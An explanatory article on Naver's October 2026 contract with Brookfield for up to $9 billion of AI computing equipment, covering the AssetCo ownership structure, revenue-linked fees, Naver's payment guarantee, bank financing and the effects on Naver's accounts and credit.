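# Naver's AI computing deal with Brookfield, worth up to $9 billion (October 2026)

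## What did Naver and Brookfield agree, and how did they get there?

On 27 October 2026 the South Korean internet company Naver signed a contract with the asset manager Brookfield for up to $9 billion of computing equipment. Brookfield will set up and own a company, provisionally named AssetCo, which will buy AI chips and data centre capacity and supply computing power to Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud will sell it to its own customers and pay AssetCo a usage fee linked to its revenue. *네이버 "브룩필드와 90억 달러 컴퓨팅 인프라 확보 계약 체결"* (박, 2026) reported that day that Naver had guaranteed those payments for up to eight years. The American chip company Nvidia had made its planned purchase of $1 billion of Naver shares conditional on Naver first securing the equipment, and the contract met that condition.

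### Chips, megawatts and special purpose companies

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images but also suit AI because they carry out many simple calculations at once. AI companies use them for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which a trained model answers requests. "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data centre built to do both, and Naver uses the term for this project. 정 (2026), in *네이버 이해진·최수연, 브룩필드行⋯AI 인프라 논의할 듯*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, likened an ordinary data centre to a warehouse that keeps mail and search running, and an AI factory to a plant that takes in data and turns out AI services. The term is partly salesmanship. Physically, an AI factory is a data centre densely packed with GPUs, and it needs enough power and cooling to run them.

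Operators state the size of such a site in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. Naver plans to start with 55 MW in the first half of 2027 and reach 200 MW in 2028. In its notes from a July summit in San Francisco, NVIDIA equated 200 MW with roughly 100,000 of its Vera Rubin GPUs, or about 2 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. At that ratio, the first 55 MW would power about 27,500 GPUs. Two sites with equal power can still differ a good deal in the computing they deliver, depending on how fast their chips are.

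AssetCo is a special purpose company, which investors create to hold a single set of assets and the related contracts apart from the rest of their business. This lets them judge the project by its own equipment and income. AssetCo's founder is Brookfield's AI Infrastructure Fund, according to Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion*. *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약* (김, 2026) reports that Brookfield's side will hold all the shares, but Naver will count AssetCo as a subsidiary.

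### The parties

Lee Hae-jin founded Naver in 1999 and chairs its board. Choi Soo-yeon is chief executive. The company runs South Korea's leading search engine, along with shopping, payments and cloud businesses. Its 2025 sales were 12.04 trillion won, or $8.18 billion at the conversion used in July's joint announcement of the Brookfield plan (NVIDIA, 2026). The Brookfield contract, worth up to $9 billion, could therefore be about as large as Naver's annual sales.

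Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that sells computing to other organisations, will operate the AI factory. Naver already runs around 100,000 GPUs and has secured space for them at some twenty sites around the country, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.5% 취득⋯"AI 인프라 사업 본격 확대"(종합)*. It also sells GPU-as-a-service, in which customers pay to use the chips while the seller keeps the hardware. But it lacked a way to do this on a much larger scale without buying all the equipment itself.

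Brookfield manages more than $1 trillion for institutions and individuals, invested in infrastructure, energy, property, private companies and credit. It has worked in South Korea since 2014 and manages about $12 billion of assets there, so the Naver contract, if fully used, would increase that total by three quarters.

News reports describe Brookfield as either Canadian or US-based. Both labels have a basis, because two listed companies share the name. Brookfield Corporation, the parent, has its head office in Toronto. Brookfield Asset Management, the fund manager, is incorporated in Canada but moved its head office to New York in 2024. BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield to commit up to $9 billion to expand South Korean AI* (2026) named the fund manager as the investor, and the fund manager issued Brookfield's own copy of the July announcement. Reporters easily confuse the two companies. When Bruce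 Flatt visited Naver in September, Nam's *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* (2026) called him chief executive of Brookfield Asset Management, while Financial News' *NAVER accelerates 1GW AI Factory project* (2026) called him chair of Brookfield Corporation.

Nvidia designs the GPUs. For the project, Naver has also chosen Nvidia's DSX, a standard design and software for building and operating AI factories. Nvidia both supplies the equipment and owns shares in the company that will sell access to it.

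### From the June plan to the October contract

Naver and Nvidia took the first public step without Brookfield. On 8 June 2026 (still 7 June in the United States), they announced that Naver would build AI factories on the DSX design, starting with 55 MW at GAK Sejong, Naver's large data centre in the city of Sejong, and expanding to "gigawatt scale" (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited Lee Hae-jin at Naver's offices in Seongnam that day. The announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) included no price or source of funding.

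Brookfield was a natural place to look for it. In November 2025 the company had launched a programme with Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority to invest up to $100 billion in AI infrastructure worldwide, including GPUs. On 20 July 2026 정 reported that Lee Hae-jin and Choi would soon visit Brookfield's head office in Toronto with Naver's chief financial officer, Kim Hee-cheol. Some observers took Kim's inclusion as a sign that the talks were nearly over.

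On 24 July (25 July in Korea), Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield presented a joint plan at an AI summit in San Francisco, during a visit by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. Nvidia would invest $1 billion in Naver, Brookfield would provide up to $9 billion for the project, and Naver would find any other funding it needed. The plan increased the first stage of the AI factory from 55 MW to 200 MW.

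Brookfield's part of this rested on a nonbinding term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal so that lawyers can write a contract from it, but leaves either side free to walk away. Some of the language around the announcement was much firmer. In the same release, Lee Hae-jin spoke of "our infrastructure supply agreement with Brookfield", and in September Nam wrote that Brookfield had "committed" the money in July, though Naver could not yet have enforced any such commitment.

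In a filing on Monday 27 July, Naver disclosed that it would issue new shares to Nvidia, with payment due by 30 October. NewsTomato's *네이버, 엔비디아에 1.48조 규모 유상증자* (2026) reported that Nvidia would pay only if Naver secured at least $9 billion of computing infrastructure, not counting Nvidia's own money. A term sheet could not meet that condition, so Naver had about three months to turn it into a contract. Brookfield had proposed project financing, in which the investor is repaid mainly from the project's own income, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, 엔비디아와 동맹 맺고 AI 팩토리 승부수 [종합2]*. Nine tenths of the headline sum was still under negotiation on the afternoon of 27 July, when Naver's shares were up about 9%.

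Flatt and Lee Hae-jin met in Seongnam on 3 September to go over the project. By then the companies had an outline of the structure. Brookfield's special purpose company would own the equipment, and a Naver subsidiary would lease computing from it, resell that computing and pay fees. Flatt told Naver that Brookfield wanted to give practical help as well as money, and Brookfield said it intended to stay for later phases.

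The binding contract followed on 27 October, three days before the date set for Nvidia's payment. Naver disclosed it as a correction to its earlier filing on future business plans (변, 2026, *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진*).

As in July, the ceiling was $9 billion and the target was 200 MW in 2028. But Brookfield was now obliged to fund the equipment and Naver Cloud to pay for using it, with Naver guaranteeing Naver Cloud's obligation. The July announcement had not mentioned a guarantee. The operator also seems to have changed, or at least become clearer. Nam wrote in September that Naver would set up a wholly owned subsidiary as the operator, while the October reports named Naver Cloud.

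Naver also presented the signing as the start of the full 1 GW project, which goes further than the contract does. According to Nam, Brookfield's $9 billion is for the 200 MW first phase, and the remaining 800 MW has no comparable funding.

Nvidia did not pay by 30 October. That day, Naver published a new timetable, under which it would fix the number of shares on 3 November and receive the money on 6 November (The Korea Times, *Nvidia to make $1 bil. investment in Naver next week*, 2026). Nvidia paid in full on the new date, which gave it about 4.13% of Naver (정, *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로*, 2026). Naver set 27 November for the listing of the new shares.

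On 12 November Naver announced that the AI factory's first customer, an American company that specialises in inference, had signed a contract worth 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion). *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* (Lee, 2026) also reports that Naver was in talks with more than ten other companies.

### Why "up to" $9 billion, and why the won figure fell

Brookfield has agreed to spend up to $9 billion. AssetCo will order the equipment in separate batches, or tranches, and the total of those orders will determine how much Brookfield actually spends.

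Some reports, including one in The Korea Times on 30 October, say "at least $9 billion" rather than "up to $9 billion". "At least" refers to the minimum value of infrastructure that Nvidia wanted Naver to secure before Nvidia bought shares. Brookfield was willing to provide no more than $9 billion, so a contract with exactly that ceiling satisfied both. Nvidia's payment is therefore evidence that the funding is available, but not that AssetCo will use all of it.

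The figure of $10 billion, as in The Korea Times' *Naver wins $10 bil. investment from Nvidia, Brookfield* (2026), adds Nvidia's $1 billion share purchase to Brookfield's maximum of $9 billion. This total is convenient but slightly misleading, because Nvidia's money went to Naver itself in exchange for shares, while Brookfield's will go into equipment that AssetCo owns and Naver Cloud will pay to use.

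Korean reports usually give the sum in won as well, and there it appears to shrink, from about 13 trillion won in July to 11.9 trillion in October. Brookfield did not reduce its offer. The won had risen against the dollar, so the same number of dollars converted into fewer won. Nvidia's $1 billion went through the same change, and the conversions that reporters and Naver used at each stage imply these exchange rates:

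| Date (2026) | Sum in dollars | Sum in won | Won per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | $9 billion (Brookfield) | 13.17 trillion | 1,463 |
| 27 July | $1 billion (Nvidia) | 1.481 trillion | 1,481 |
| 27 October | $9 billion (Brookfield) | 11.93 trillion | 1,325 |
| 3 November | $1 billion (Nvidia) | 1.341 trillion | 1,341 |

The first figure comes from 정 (2026), in *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자⋯새로운 도약 계기" [종합]*, and the October figure from 박. Between those dates the dollar fell by a little over 9% against the won, which reduced the reported size of the Brookfield deal by about 1.2 trillion won. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 네이버에 1조3412억원 투자 확정⋯3대 주주로, 지분 4.13% 전망*, attributed the drop of about 140 billion won in Nvidia's purchase to the exchange rate and confirmed that the dollar amount had stayed the same.

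Naver reports its sales in won, so the exchange rate also affects how large the deal looks relative to the company. Brookfield's ceiling was about 9% more than Naver's 2025 sales at the July rate, but about 1% less at the October rate.

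## How does the money move between Brookfield, Naver and the customers?

Customers pay Naver Cloud for computing, Naver Cloud pays part of that income to AssetCo, and AssetCo uses its share to recover the cost of the equipment and earn a return for Brookfield. Each tranche is handled separately, and Naver Cloud must make payments on each for six years. Naver has not disclosed whether Naver Cloud must pay a minimum fee for equipment that earns nothing. This is the main gap in the published terms, because the answer determines whether Brookfield or Naver loses money when customers leave.

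### One tranche, from order to payment

When Naver announced its first contract in November, it said it would confirm demand before bringing in equipment, according to *최수연이 내세운 ‘2조 AI 수주’...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다* (전, 2026), an article based partly on Naver's October filings. The first customer wants about 20 MW, a tenth of the capacity planned for 2028, on a mix of Nvidia's B300 GPUs and its newer Vera Rubin platform.

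Signing customers first also helps to raise the money. Naver would mainly seek long-term contracts for now because outside funders want a project's income to be predictable, according to 최 (2026) in *네이버 기관투자자 NDR 후기*, a broker's notes on Naver's June meetings with institutional investors.

Brookfield's AI Infrastructure Fund then puts money into AssetCo, which buys the GPUs from Nvidia along with the data centre equipment. Telecompaper reports that AssetCo will "develop and manage" the infrastructure. But Naver says it and Naver Cloud will lead the business, using their experience of running data centres, so it is unclear how the companies will divide the daily work.

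Naver Cloud never owns the chips. It receives their computing power from AssetCo as GPU-as-a-service, does the work needed to make the GPUs usable, and sells its own service to the customer. Edaily describes a standard server system that Naver aims to use to launch a service within a month of obtaining the hardware, as well as systems for allocating GPUs, monitoring them and recovering automatically from faults.

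The customer pays Naver Cloud, which pays AssetCo its fee and keeps the rest. 최 described this margin as the difference between the selling price and the lease fee. Naver also has to pay its own costs out of this margin. *네이버의 AI Factory 사업 추진계획 및 유상증자 발표* (하 and 송, 2026), a July comment from the credit rating agency Korea Ratings, listed electricity and floor space among them.

### How the fee works

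In the October contract, the fee depends on business revenue. An earlier draft seems to have worked differently, since *Naver Unveils Blueprint for AI Factory* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that Naver's operating company would pay according to usage. The two formulas give similar fees while prices hold steady, but different fees when prices fall.

Suppose, using invented prices, that Naver Cloud sells an hour of GPU time for $4, pays AssetCo $2.80 and keeps $1.20. If the market price drops to $3 and the fee is fixed at $2.80 for each hour used, Naver Cloud keeps 20 cents. If the fee is instead 70% of revenue, Naver Cloud keeps 90 cents and AssetCo's income falls to $2.10. Naver might therefore prefer a revenue-linked fee. Naver expects the arrangement to help it manage the financial burden of the early years, as 박 reported.

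"Business revenue" could mean the income from one tranche or from the whole AI factory. If Naver Cloud calculates the fee on the whole business, income from busy GPUs could help pay for idle ones. The filing treats the payment obligation separately for each tranche, which suggests separate accounts, but Naver has not published the fee formula.

Each tranche's six years start when its payment obligation begins, so a tranche that starts in the first half of 2027 would run until the first half of 2033. Naver's guarantee of the fees runs until the end of 2034, so it covers all six years only for tranches that start by the end of 2028. That fits the plan to reach 200 MW in 2028.

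It is less clear when Naver Cloud's fees start. They could start when the equipment is delivered, when it begins working or when a customer first uses it. Any delay between delivery and first use could be expensive for Naver Cloud, because it might owe fees before it has income. 하 and 송 expected customer revenue to lag behind the investment in the early stages.

### When a tranche earns nothing

전 asks whether the fee for that equipment would fall to zero if the first customer did not renew and Naver Cloud took time to find another. Naver's October filing gives the six-year period but neither specifies nor rules out a minimum fee for times without outside revenue.

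An example shows why the answer matters. Suppose AssetCo spends $900 million on a 20 MW tranche, a tenth of Brookfield's $9 billion limit for a tenth of the planned capacity. One customer pays $300 million a year, about what the first contract would bring in if its $1.5 billion were spread evenly over five years. Naver Cloud passes on 70% of its revenue, a share chosen only for illustration. After four years the customer leaves, and nobody replaces it.

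Under **a pure revenue share**, AssetCo receives $210 million a year for four years and then nothing. Its total of $840 million is $60 million less than the equipment cost, so Brookfield loses money even before interest. Naver Cloud keeps $360 million towards its running costs and owes no fee for the two empty years.

Now suppose Naver Cloud must pay a fixed minimum of $200 million a year. Nothing changes in the first four years, because the revenue share is already higher than that. Over the last two years, Naver Cloud pays $400 million for equipment that earns nothing. AssetCo ends up with $340 million more than it spent, and Naver Cloud pays out $40 million more than it takes in, before paying for staff or electricity.

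The table also includes two cases for comparison, one in which a customer stays for all six years and one in which Naver buys the same equipment itself. Amounts are in millions of dollars and leave out running costs, interest, tax and any resale value.

| Arrangement | Customer stays six years: Naver's side | Customer stays six years: AssetCo | Customer leaves after four: Naver's side | Customer leaves after four: AssetCo |
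|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure revenue share | +540 | +360 | +360 | −60 |
| Revenue share with a $200 million minimum | +540 | +360 | −40 | +340 |
| Naver buys the equipment | +900 | none | +300 | none |

If the customer stays, the minimum makes no difference. It works like insurance for Brookfield, and Naver pays out when demand fails.

The contract may well include a minimum payment. With a pure revenue share, Naver Cloud would owe nothing on an idle tranche, so Naver's guarantee of the fees would protect Brookfield only if Naver Cloud collected money from customers and failed to pass on AssetCo's share. An investor putting up as much as $9 billion would probably want more protection than that. 하 and 송 warned in July, before the contract existed, that Naver might take on fixed payments for the long-term use of the infrastructure. In the same week, 정 (2026) argued in *엔비디아는 GPU 판매, 브룩필드는 이자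 받고…네이버 14조원의 계산* that the risk and the burden of repayment fell on Naver. That would be accurate if the contract set a high minimum, because the fees would then be much like loan repayments.

However, Naver has consistently described the fee as dependent on revenue, and it could have negotiated away the fixed payments that 하 and 송 had in mind. The companies may also have compromised on a low minimum or a fee that Naver Cloud can postpone until revenue recovers. Some minimum seems more likely than none, but the public terms don't show whether there is one.

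### Renting compared with buying

Naver could have bought the GPUs itself, as it did for its existing services. In the example, that would have left it with $900 million instead of $540 million if the customer stayed. The $360 million difference is roughly what Naver would pay to use Brookfield's money. The real price could be much higher or lower, since it depends on the undisclosed revenue share.

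In return, Naver can build far more than it could easily afford alone. According to asiae.co.kr's *Naver to Strengthen AI Infrastructure Investment* (2025), its finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol, expected in November 2025 that Naver would spend about 1 trillion won on facilities, including GPUs. He thought new businesses such as physical AI (AI for robots and other machines) would require 1 trillion won for GPUs alone. Brookfield could provide up to about twelve times that amount. 하 and 송 thought outside capital made sense for Naver, which has less money than the largest American cloud companies, because it spreads the financial burden and lets the business grow faster.

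Tranches also reduce the risk of buying too much at once. 유 (2026), in *18조원 지급보증 안은 네이버···AI 팩토리 고객 확보가 성패 가른다*, points out that Naver can adjust the size of the investment to demand. If only half the expected customers appear, AssetCo can order less equipment. But this flexibility largely ends once AssetCo has placed an order. By then the equipment has been bought, and Naver Cloud has a six-year obligation whose size in a bad year is unknown.

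Under a pure revenue share, Brookfield would carry much of the risk that GPUs stand idle or that newer models push down the price of computing. A high enough minimum would shift most of that risk to Naver, even though Naver wouldn't own the chips. In the example, Naver's side does worse under the minimum than if it had bought the equipment, whether the customer leaves or stays. But renting would spare it from raising $900 million at the start, which may be reason enough to accept the terms.

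### Who funds AssetCo, and who keeps the equipment

Brookfield's side holds all the shares in AssetCo under the October contract. Lee reported in August that Naver had considered taking a minority stake to help secure its supply of computing.

AssetCo could borrow part of the $9 billion, as companies set up for a single project often do, so Brookfield's fund may not provide all of it. Neither Brookfield nor Naver appears to have published the split between equity (the owners' money) and debt.

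The split between debt and Brookfield's own money affects how much Brookfield would lose on a bad tranche. Suppose AssetCo borrowed 70% of the $900 million in the example at 7% interest and repaid it over six years in equal instalments, totalling about $132 million a year. If the customer left after four years and there was no minimum fee, AssetCo could still repay the loan by saving some of its earlier income. But Brookfield would get back only about $47 million of the $270 million it had put in. Lenders would also dislike relying on those savings, so the more AssetCo borrows, the more pressure there will be for a minimum fee.

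AssetCo will own the equipment during the six years and, by default, afterwards. The published terms include no option for Naver to buy it and no date when ownership passes to Naver. After six years, the GPUs may be worth little because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Power and cooling equipment usually lasts longer. If customers still want the older chips, Naver Cloud may need a new agreement with AssetCo to keep selling access to them, whereas if it owned them, it could keep using them without paying a fee.

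Naver will need money for the project too. Its direct investment was still undecided in July, when 하 and 송 noted that Naver would lead in securing, building and running the data centre sites and would also invest in its own data centres and GPUs. Part of the money will come from Nvidia's purchase of Naver shares. Naver has set aside all the proceeds for its AI factory business, and in July it planned to spend 5 billion won of them in 2026, 692 billion in 2027 and about 784 billion from 2028. Because the won has since risen, Nvidia's dollars converted into about 140 billion won less than that plan assumed, so Naver will have to cut its planned spending or find the difference elsewhere.

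### The change of operator

Naver's plans for the company in the middle of these payments changed over the summer. The June investor notes described the usual model as a dedicated operating subsidiary that Naver would control, with a strategic partner also holding shares. By August, Naver planned to own all of the operator, which *NVIDIA Leads the Way in GPUs, Brookfield Invests $9 Billion* (Lee, 2026) described as a newly established subsidiary. Nam gave much the same account in September.

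Naver does not seem to have explained why it chose Naver Cloud instead in October. A plausible reason is that Naver Cloud already has the staff and systems for selling GPU services, so Naver does not have to build a second organisation to do the same job.

If the AI factory doesn't earn enough to cover the fees owed to AssetCo, Naver Cloud may have to pay the rest from its other businesses' earnings. A new company would have had little besides the AI factory's own income to pay with.

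Reports of the October contract describe only one new subsidiary, AssetCo, which owns the equipment and does not sell to customers. They do not mention a second operating company, though Naver could still create one later, perhaps for sites abroad. Other companies may also be involved, since according to 전, Naver's guarantee covers what Naver Cloud owes to "AssetCo and others". The others have not been named yet.

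## What has Naver guaranteed, and whose debt is it?

Naver has guaranteed the fees that Naver Cloud will owe under the Brookfield contracts until the end of 2034, which it estimates at 18.74 trillion won. That equals 64.73% of Naver's equity (its assets minus its debts). AssetCo will legally owe the loans that pay for most of the equipment, and nothing in the published terms obliges Naver to repay them directly. But AssetCo will depend on the guaranteed fees to repay its lenders, and Naver will have to include AssetCo's debts in its group accounts.

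### Why the guarantee is larger than the investment

The guarantee of 18.74 trillion won is about 57% larger than the most Brookfield has agreed to invest, $9 billion, which was worth about 11.9 trillion won on the day of the contract. The $9 billion is a budget for buying equipment. The 18.74 trillion won is what Naver expects Naver Cloud to pay to use that equipment if AssetCo spends the whole budget, according to 전.

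Like any company that rents out equipment, AssetCo has to charge more than it paid. The extra 6.8 trillion won would have to cover the interest on its loans and a profit for Brookfield. It may also include insurance, maintenance, taxes and the cost of any data centre work that AssetCo does itself. If Naver counted South Korea's 10% value-added tax, the tax would be about 1.7 trillion won. Some of the money may not go to AssetCo, because the guarantee also covers payments to unnamed "others".

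A rough calculation suggests that loan interest can't explain the whole gap. If AssetCo spent 11.9 trillion won upfront, received 18.74 trillion won in six equal yearly payments and had no other costs, it would earn nearly 15% a year. Banks would normally charge much less than that for a project backed by Naver.

Because the fee depends on revenue, the estimate must also rely on a sales forecast, which Naver has not published. If the price of computing falls, Naver Cloud could owe much less than 18.74 trillion won, unless the contract sets a high minimum fee.

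Naver Cloud also won't owe the full amount at any one time, because the tranches will start at different times and the amount due on each will shrink as Naver Cloud pays. Suppose 55 MW starts in mid-2027, another 45 MW at the end of that year and the last 100 MW in mid-2028, and that each tranche's cost is proportional to its power and paid in equal installments over six years. The amount outstanding would then peak at about 17.5 trillion won in mid-2028 and fall to about 9.7 trillion won by the end of 2030.

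Naver's guarantees could exceed 18.74 trillion won because they also cover any damages and contractual penalties that Naver Cloud might owe under the investment, operating and GPU supply contracts. 전 reports that Naver left these out of the figure because it could not estimate them without knowing whether they would ever fall due.

They could matter most if Naver Cloud wanted to leave early. Long-term supply contracts often require a customer who leaves to compensate the supplier for lost income. If these contracts do too, Naver Cloud could owe a large sum for equipment it had stopped using, even if they set no minimum fee. The published terms do not include the cost of leaving.

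### What Naver charges for the guarantee

Naver Cloud will pay Naver for the guarantee at a rate of 0.4375% a year. Naver put the total at about 670.7 billion won in a separate filing on transactions between its companies. It appears to have reached that figure like this:

18.74 trillion won × 0.4375% × 8.18 years ≈ 670.7 billion won

The 8.18 years run from the signing on 27 October 2026 to the end of 2034. Naver therefore seems to have applied the rate to the full 18.74 trillion won for the whole period, including the months before any equipment arrives and the last years, when little will remain to pay. If it charged only for the outstanding payments on tranches already in use, the fee would be much lower, at about 246 billion won. This assumes equal payments, so that each tranche has on average half its cost outstanding over six years, which is equivalent to the full amount for three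 years.

At the disclosed estimate, Naver Cloud would pay Naver a guarantee fee of about 82 billion won a year, roughly half its 2025 net profit of 166 billion won. But Naver owns all of Naver Cloud, so the fee cancels out in the group accounts. Companies often charge their subsidiaries for guarantees because tax or competition authorities might treat a free guarantee as a hidden subsidy.

The low rate is also weak evidence that the guarantee is safe, because Naver set it for its own subsidiary. An independent guarantor would charge 0.4375% only if it expected smaller average yearly losses, and no outside guarantor has agreed to take the risk at that rate.

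### Who borrows the money

Most of the money for the equipment will come from South Korean lenders. On 1 November, five days after Naver announced the guarantee, KB Kookmin Bank said it had been chosen to arrange the loans. Park (2026), in *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing*, put the project's cost at 12.6 trillion won, of which loans will provide about 10.7 trillion, or 85%. The remaining 1.9 trillion won, about $1.4 billion, will presumably come from Brookfield's fund.

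The bank's total is about 0.7 trillion won more than Brookfield's $9 billion limit was worth on the day of the contract. Neither company has explained the difference. The bank may have included interest during construction, taxes or the cash reserve that lenders often require for such projects.

KB Kookmin is arranging a syndicated loan, in which several institutions lend to the same borrower. Hana Bank, Shinhan Bank, Woori Bank and NH Investment & Securities are reportedly taking part. KB Kookmin says the loan is the largest of its kind in South Korea's history and the country's first loan to finance GPUs.

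GPUs are poor collateral because a six-year-old GPU may be worth very little, while an office building may have kept its value if the borrower defaults and the bank has to sell it. *네이버클라우드에 공급할 GPU...KB국민은행, 10.7조 금융주선 맡는다* (전, 2026) reports that the financing relies instead on the cash AssetCo will receive from its long-term supply contract with Naver Cloud. Lenders were also expected to consider Naver Cloud's ability to pay and the chips' uncertain resale value, according to *KB Kookmin Wins Mandate to Lead Record $8 Billion Loan* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cited The Korea Herald. KB Kookmin has not disclosed the interest rate or other loan terms.

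Lenders had reason to want more than Naver Cloud's promise. If AssetCo spent the full budget, payments in the busiest years would average about 3.1 trillion won a year, twice Naver Cloud's 2025 revenue of 1.55 trillion. Naver Cloud's equity was 0.66 trillion won at the end of 2025, and Naver has guaranteed more than 28 times that amount.

The high share of debt also leaves little room for losses. In the earlier example, the customer for a $900 million tranche leaves after four years, there is no minimum fee, and the loan carries 7% interest. AssetCo could still repay the loan if it had borrowed 70% of the cost, but at 85% it would fall about $123 million short, and both Brookfield and the lenders would lose money.

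In early October the financing still looked uncertain. Choi (2026), in *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders*, quoted someone in the project finance industry as saying that lenders "cannot move quickly" because they doubted the real demand for AI data centres and GPUs. Naver and Brookfield were still working on the structure, and their initial 12-week negotiating period was about to expire. The timing suggests that Naver's guarantee helped to persuade the banks, although neither the banks nor Naver has said so.

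AssetCo borrows the money and owes it to the lenders. Naver Cloud owes AssetCo fees, and Naver must pay those fees if Naver Cloud does not. Project lenders usually take the borrower's rights to such payments as security, which could let them demand the guaranteed payments directly from Naver. But the published guarantee covers only what Naver Cloud owes, so it would not require Naver to make up the difference if AssetCo ran short of money while Naver Cloud owed it nothing.

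### Why AssetCo counts as a Naver subsidiary

Brookfield's side will own every share in AssetCo, but Naver will treat it as a subsidiary because Naver controls it, 김 reports. South Korean listed companies follow a local version of IFRS 10, the international accounting standard for group accounts, which defines a subsidiary as a company that another company controls. Owning most of the shares is the most common way to have control, but not the only one.

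Under IFRS 10, a company controls another if it can direct the activities that most affect the other's financial results, its own gains or losses vary with those results, and it can use its power to change those gains or losses. For AssetCo, the most important activities are probably ordering equipment to match demand, finding customers and keeping the GPUs busy. Naver and Naver Cloud will lead all three. Naver's income also varies with AssetCo's results, because Naver Cloud keeps the revenue left after paying the fee, and the guarantee exposes Naver to losses if those results are poor.

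Naver hasn't published its full reasoning, so it's unclear how much weight it gave each of these points. Shareholder votes often matter little in a special purpose company, because the founders settle most of the important decisions in contracts at the start.

Naver already consolidates Kream, a marketplace for limited-edition goods, even though its group owns only 43.3% of the company, according to 삼정회계법인's *네이버 주식회사와 그 종속회사 연결재무제표에 대한 감사보고서* (2026), the auditor's report on Naver's 2025 accounts. Naver treats it as a subsidiary because of the make-up of Kream's shareholders and board. AssetCo is a more extreme case because Naver will own none of it.

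### What consolidation does to Naver's accounts

Consolidation means adding a subsidiary's assets, debts, income and expenses to those of the group, then removing any payments between group companies. Naver's group accounts will therefore include AssetCo's GPUs as assets and its bank loans as debts. The fees Naver Cloud pays AssetCo will not appear in those accounts, since both companies belong to the group.

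The next table shows Naver's balance sheet at the end of 2025 with all the financing that KB Kookmin described added to it. All of that financing apart from the loans is assumed to be Brookfield's equity. Amounts are in trillions of won.

| | Naver, end of 2025 | With AssetCo's full financing |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| All liabilities | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| Loans and bonds within those liabilities | 3.0 | 13.7 |
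| Equity, including outside owners' shares | 29.0 | 30.9 |

Loans and bonds would more than quadruple, and total liabilities would rise from 42% to 74% of equity. Naver is unlikely to report exactly these figures, because AssetCo will borrow in stages and may repay some early loans before it takes out the last ones. The table also leaves out Nvidia's share purchase and any growth in Naver's other businesses.

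Adding the 18.74 trillion won guarantee to these debts would count much of the same money twice, because AssetCo will use the guaranteed fees to repay its loans.

Profits will change too, mainly through depreciation, the yearly expense that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If the group wrote off 12.6 trillion won evenly over six years, depreciation would be about 2.1 trillion won a year, nearly as much as Naver's 2025 operating profit of 2.2 trillion. Buildings and power equipment should last longer, which would reduce the yearly amount. Revenue from the AI factory will offset some or all of this expense, but depreciation continues even when the GPUs are idle.

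Naver's shareholders might not bear all of the consolidated losses. Accountants divide a group's profit or loss between the parent's shareholders and the outside owners of its subsidiaries, and Brookfield would be one of those outside owners. In 2025, for example, Naver's group made a net profit of 1.82 trillion won, but the share belonging to Naver's shareholders was higher, at 1.95 trillion won, because outside owners absorbed losses of 134 billion won.

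Brookfield's share of the loss on an idle tranche would depend on whether Naver Cloud must pay a minimum fee. The group's total profit could be the same either way, so investors will need to look at how Naver divides it.

### Is the deal "asset-light"?

In August, *Naver taps Brookfield for up to US$9 billion in data center financing* (Wang, 2026) reported that Naver was considering an "asset-light" structure, in which a Brookfield-led company would own the GPUs. An analyst quoted in Edaily's *Stock Reports* had used the same term in July and described the financing as off-balance-sheet, meaning the debt would not appear in Naver's accounts. He thought worries about the project's profitability were excessive.

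The description is accurate about legal ownership and the initial cash. Naver Cloud's separate accounts may also look lighter than if it had bought the chips.

But the financing will still be on the group's balance sheet. Once Naver consolidates AssetCo, its accounts will include nearly the same equipment and loans as if it had borrowed to buy the chips itself. The main difference is Brookfield's equity, which covers only 15% of the cost. The October structure is therefore not "asset-light", if the term means that a company can grow without much equipment or debt on its balance sheet.

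A parent company normally doesn't have to repay a failed subsidiary's lenders, even when the subsidiary's debts appear in the parent's consolidated accounts. Naver would normally have this protection from AssetCo's lenders, but its guarantee removes much of it.

### When would Naver have to pay?

Naver says the guarantee is meant to build trust so that the companies can carry out the contract smoothly, and that it involves no actual spending or cost, 김 reports. The claim about cost is true as long as Naver Cloud pays its fees on time. Naver paid AssetCo nothing when it signed the guarantee, and may never have to pay if the AI factory has enough customers.

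If customers leave and fees remain due, Naver Cloud would first have to use its other income and its cash, which totaled 512 billion won at the end of 2025. That cash would cover about two months of payments at 3.1 trillion won a year. After that, Naver would have to pay.

Naver might choose to help before then, perhaps by lending to Naver Cloud or buying new shares in it. AssetCo would then receive its fees on time and never call on the guarantee, but the guarantee could still have cost Naver money.

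Naver could probably handle a partial shortfall. Its operations produced 3.1 trillion won of cash in 2025, about the same as the average payments in the busiest years. It also held 8.3 trillion won in cash and short-term deposits, although its payments business, Naver Financial, held 2.3 trillion won of the cash and needs money to run its own services.

Naver's equity is a less useful measure of what it could pay. Its largest asset, with a book value of 14.3 trillion won, is a stake in A Holdings, the Japanese company through which it owns part of the internet group LY Corporation. Naver could not easily sell a stake that large to cover a missed payment.

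Without the guarantee, Naver could have limited its losses by letting Naver Cloud default, though that could have damaged a subsidiary that runs many of Naver's own services. Naver has now given up most of that option, which is a loss even if it never has to pay under the guarantee.

### The credit rating

On 28 July, three months before the contract, Korea Ratings judged that the project's immediate effect on Naver's credit would be limited and that the agency should monitor the project over the medium and long term. It rated Naver AA+, the second-highest grade on its scale, with a stable outlook.

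하 and 송 expected the AI factory to make Naver a riskier business. Search, advertising and shopping produce steady profits without requiring much equipment, whereas the AI factory's profits would depend on how busy its GPUs were and how much customers paid to use them. With more fixed costs, a given fall in revenue would cause a larger fall in profit. They also thought that Naver might use up some of the financial cushion that its low debt and large cash holdings provide.

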